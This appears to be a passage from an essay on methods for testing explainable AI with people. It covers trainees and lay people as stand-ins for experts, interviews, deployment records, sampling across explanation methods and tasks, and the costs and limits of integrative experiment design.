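Students and trainees are the most obvious substitutes. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) had 194 participants in a graduate course design explanations for a device that screens for diabetic eye disease. The work took about 1,552 hours in total, or 39 forty-hour weeks, and few companies would give a researcher that much of their employees' time. Most participants wrote explanations that suited developers better than nurses or patients. Working developers might do the same, since many have similar training, but they may also have designers and clients who would object to such explanations.

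Trainees would be more useful in studies if researchers knew how to adjust trainees' results to predict what specialists would do. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found no consistent pattern for doing so. In one of the studies they reviewed, senior doctors outperformed junior ones, while another found no difference. In a third, the most experienced participants gained the most from explanations and the least experienced lost the most, which is the opposite of what Gaube and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

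Another approach is to teach lay people an invented task in which every case has an undisputed answer. *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?* (Johnson, 2025) used the made-up bone disease of the Blockies. Invented tasks let researchers recruit hundreds of people and control the AI's errors. But participants know only what the tutorial taught them, so they can't draw on outside knowledge, as the kidney specialist did when distrusting the weight an AI gave to a blood marker. Lay people are most convincing as substitutes for experts when the task needs little outside knowledge, as in the factory inspections, where online workers gained almost as much from heatmaps as the employees did.

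Researchers can also ask real experts what they would do in an imagined scenario, where their decisions have no consequences. This lets researchers ask about emergencies that would be impossible to stage, and a doctor can answer in a few minutes. However, a doctor imagining a busy ward isn't under real time pressure. She may sincerely say she would check a doubtful explanation against the medical literature and still not do it when six patients are waiting.

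Interviews, the most common qualitative method in the healthcare review, are better at finding needs that researchers hadn't thought of, such as the cross-references that doctors and teachers wanted from Mansi and colleagues' mock-up. They are poor evidence of an explanation's effects. The fraud analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that explanations had pointed them to parts of the data worth examining, but their decisions were no better. The interviews did show that one analyst ignored explanations that made no sense while another double-checked them, a difference that wasn't visible in the averages.

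Records from systems already in use show experts making decisions that matter, but they rarely allow a fair comparison between decisions made with and without explanations. Suppose Jonas, who reviews applications at a bank, opens explanations only for the difficult ones, and they raise his accuracy on those from 60% to 65%. He gets 90% of the easy ones right without explanations. The bank's records would show 65% accuracy with explanations and 90% without, even though the explanations helped.

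The bank could avoid this by switching explanations on and off at random, for different loan officers or in different weeks. That is easier to defend ethically than planting wrong advice, because the AI's recommendations stay the same. But the number of loan officers would still limit what the comparison could detect, and the bank, like Jonas, would get slow and incomplete feedback on repayment.

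### Sampling explainers and tasks

Finding more experts would solve only part of the problem. A study of 2,000 doctors reading X-rays with one kind of heatmap would give a precise estimate for that heatmap and that task. Supporting a claim about explanations in general requires testing several explanation methods and several tasks.

The statistics are the same as for experts and cases. In a random-effects model, the benefit in a particular setting is an overall average plus separate deviations for the explainer, the task and the person. Adding people reduces the uncertainty from differences between people, but not the uncertainty from differences between explainers or tasks.

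A rough estimate from Haag's data is that true effects vary between settings with a standard deviation of 0.22. If that is right, estimating the overall average to within ±0.10 takes about 19 settings, however many people take part in each. Without Haag's five unusual results, the standard deviation is closer to 0.1, and four settings would be enough. The number of settings needed to support a general claim therefore depends on whether those five results are noise, which is disputed.

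The settings tested also have to be a reasonable sample. The fraud experiment used three popular feature attribution methods, which can't represent counterfactual explanations or written rationales. In the healthcare review, 58 of the 82 studies used feature attributions, eight used counterfactuals, and only four compared explainers. But a bank choosing only between LIME and SHAP can test both and doesn't need to generalise to other methods.

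### A proposal to map the whole space

Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, propose to build this kind of sampling into experiments from the start. They argue that social scientists usually vary one or two factors and choose the rest arbitrarily, so that later reviewers can't tell why two results differ. Their alternative, integrative experiment design, has three stages:

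1. Researchers list every feature of the situation and the participants that might matter. Each possible experiment is then a point in a space with one dimension per feature.
2. They run experiments at many points across that space. With 8 yes-or-no features there are 256 possible experiments, but with 20 there are more than a million, so an algorithm may have to choose the most informative ones.
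3. They build a model that predicts the results of experiments nobody has run yet, test it on new ones and revise it.

For explanations, the dimensions might include the explanation method, how easily people can check an answer, how often the AI is wrong, the stakes, and the participants' experience. This resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's table of tasks and methods, with a procedure for deciding which cells to fill.

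Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) used such a design on a different subject in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. In these games, players can contribute money to a fund that benefits the whole group. The researchers tested whether groups do better if members can pay to fine each other. They varied 14 features, including group size and whether players could talk, across 360 conditions with 7,100 online participants.

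Fines raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But in a second, more precise round of experiments, the effect of fines on a measure of group earnings ranged from a 44% reduction to a 29% increase, depending on the setting. Someone who had tested only one setting could have concluded that fines were very harmful or very helpful. A model fitted to the first round predicted the results of the second better than either lay people or specialists did.

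Almaatouq and colleagues estimate that an integrative experiment would cost about $2 million, half for data and half for researchers' work. They put a traditional programme of about 100 papers at $10 million or more, nearly all of it for researchers' work, because they assume that data costs only $1,000 per paper. That assumption suits online participants. If experts cost ten times as much, both approaches would cost about $11 million. Recruiting enough experts would be even harder than paying for them, since the 82 studies in the healthcare review had only about 2,800 participants in total.

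Another objection, from Dubova, Musslick and colleagues (2024), is that the design risks being "prematurely exploitative", meaning that researchers would commit to a fixed set of features and experiments before they know which ones capture the subject. Olsson and Galesic point out that a list of features drawn from past studies will miss whatever those studies missed. Vaynberg and colleagues object that researchers often use one word for different things. Research on explanations has this problem too, with competing definitions of "actionable".

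In their reply, Almaatouq and colleagues accept that there is no settled method for choosing the features, but argue that researchers can correct the list as they go. If two experiments match on every listed feature but give different results, a feature must be missing. This answers the worry about a fixed list better than the worry about words, because researchers can't tell from an experiment that two teams mean different things by "use" unless they also compare the teams' measures.

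A cheaper study could use lay people for most combinations of explanation method, task and stakes, and recruit experts only for the few where the model makes a clear prediction. If the model predicted a gain of 0.5 standard deviations from heatmaps that locate hard-to-find faults, testing that would take about 63 experts per group. A predicted gain of 0.09 would take 1,940 per group.
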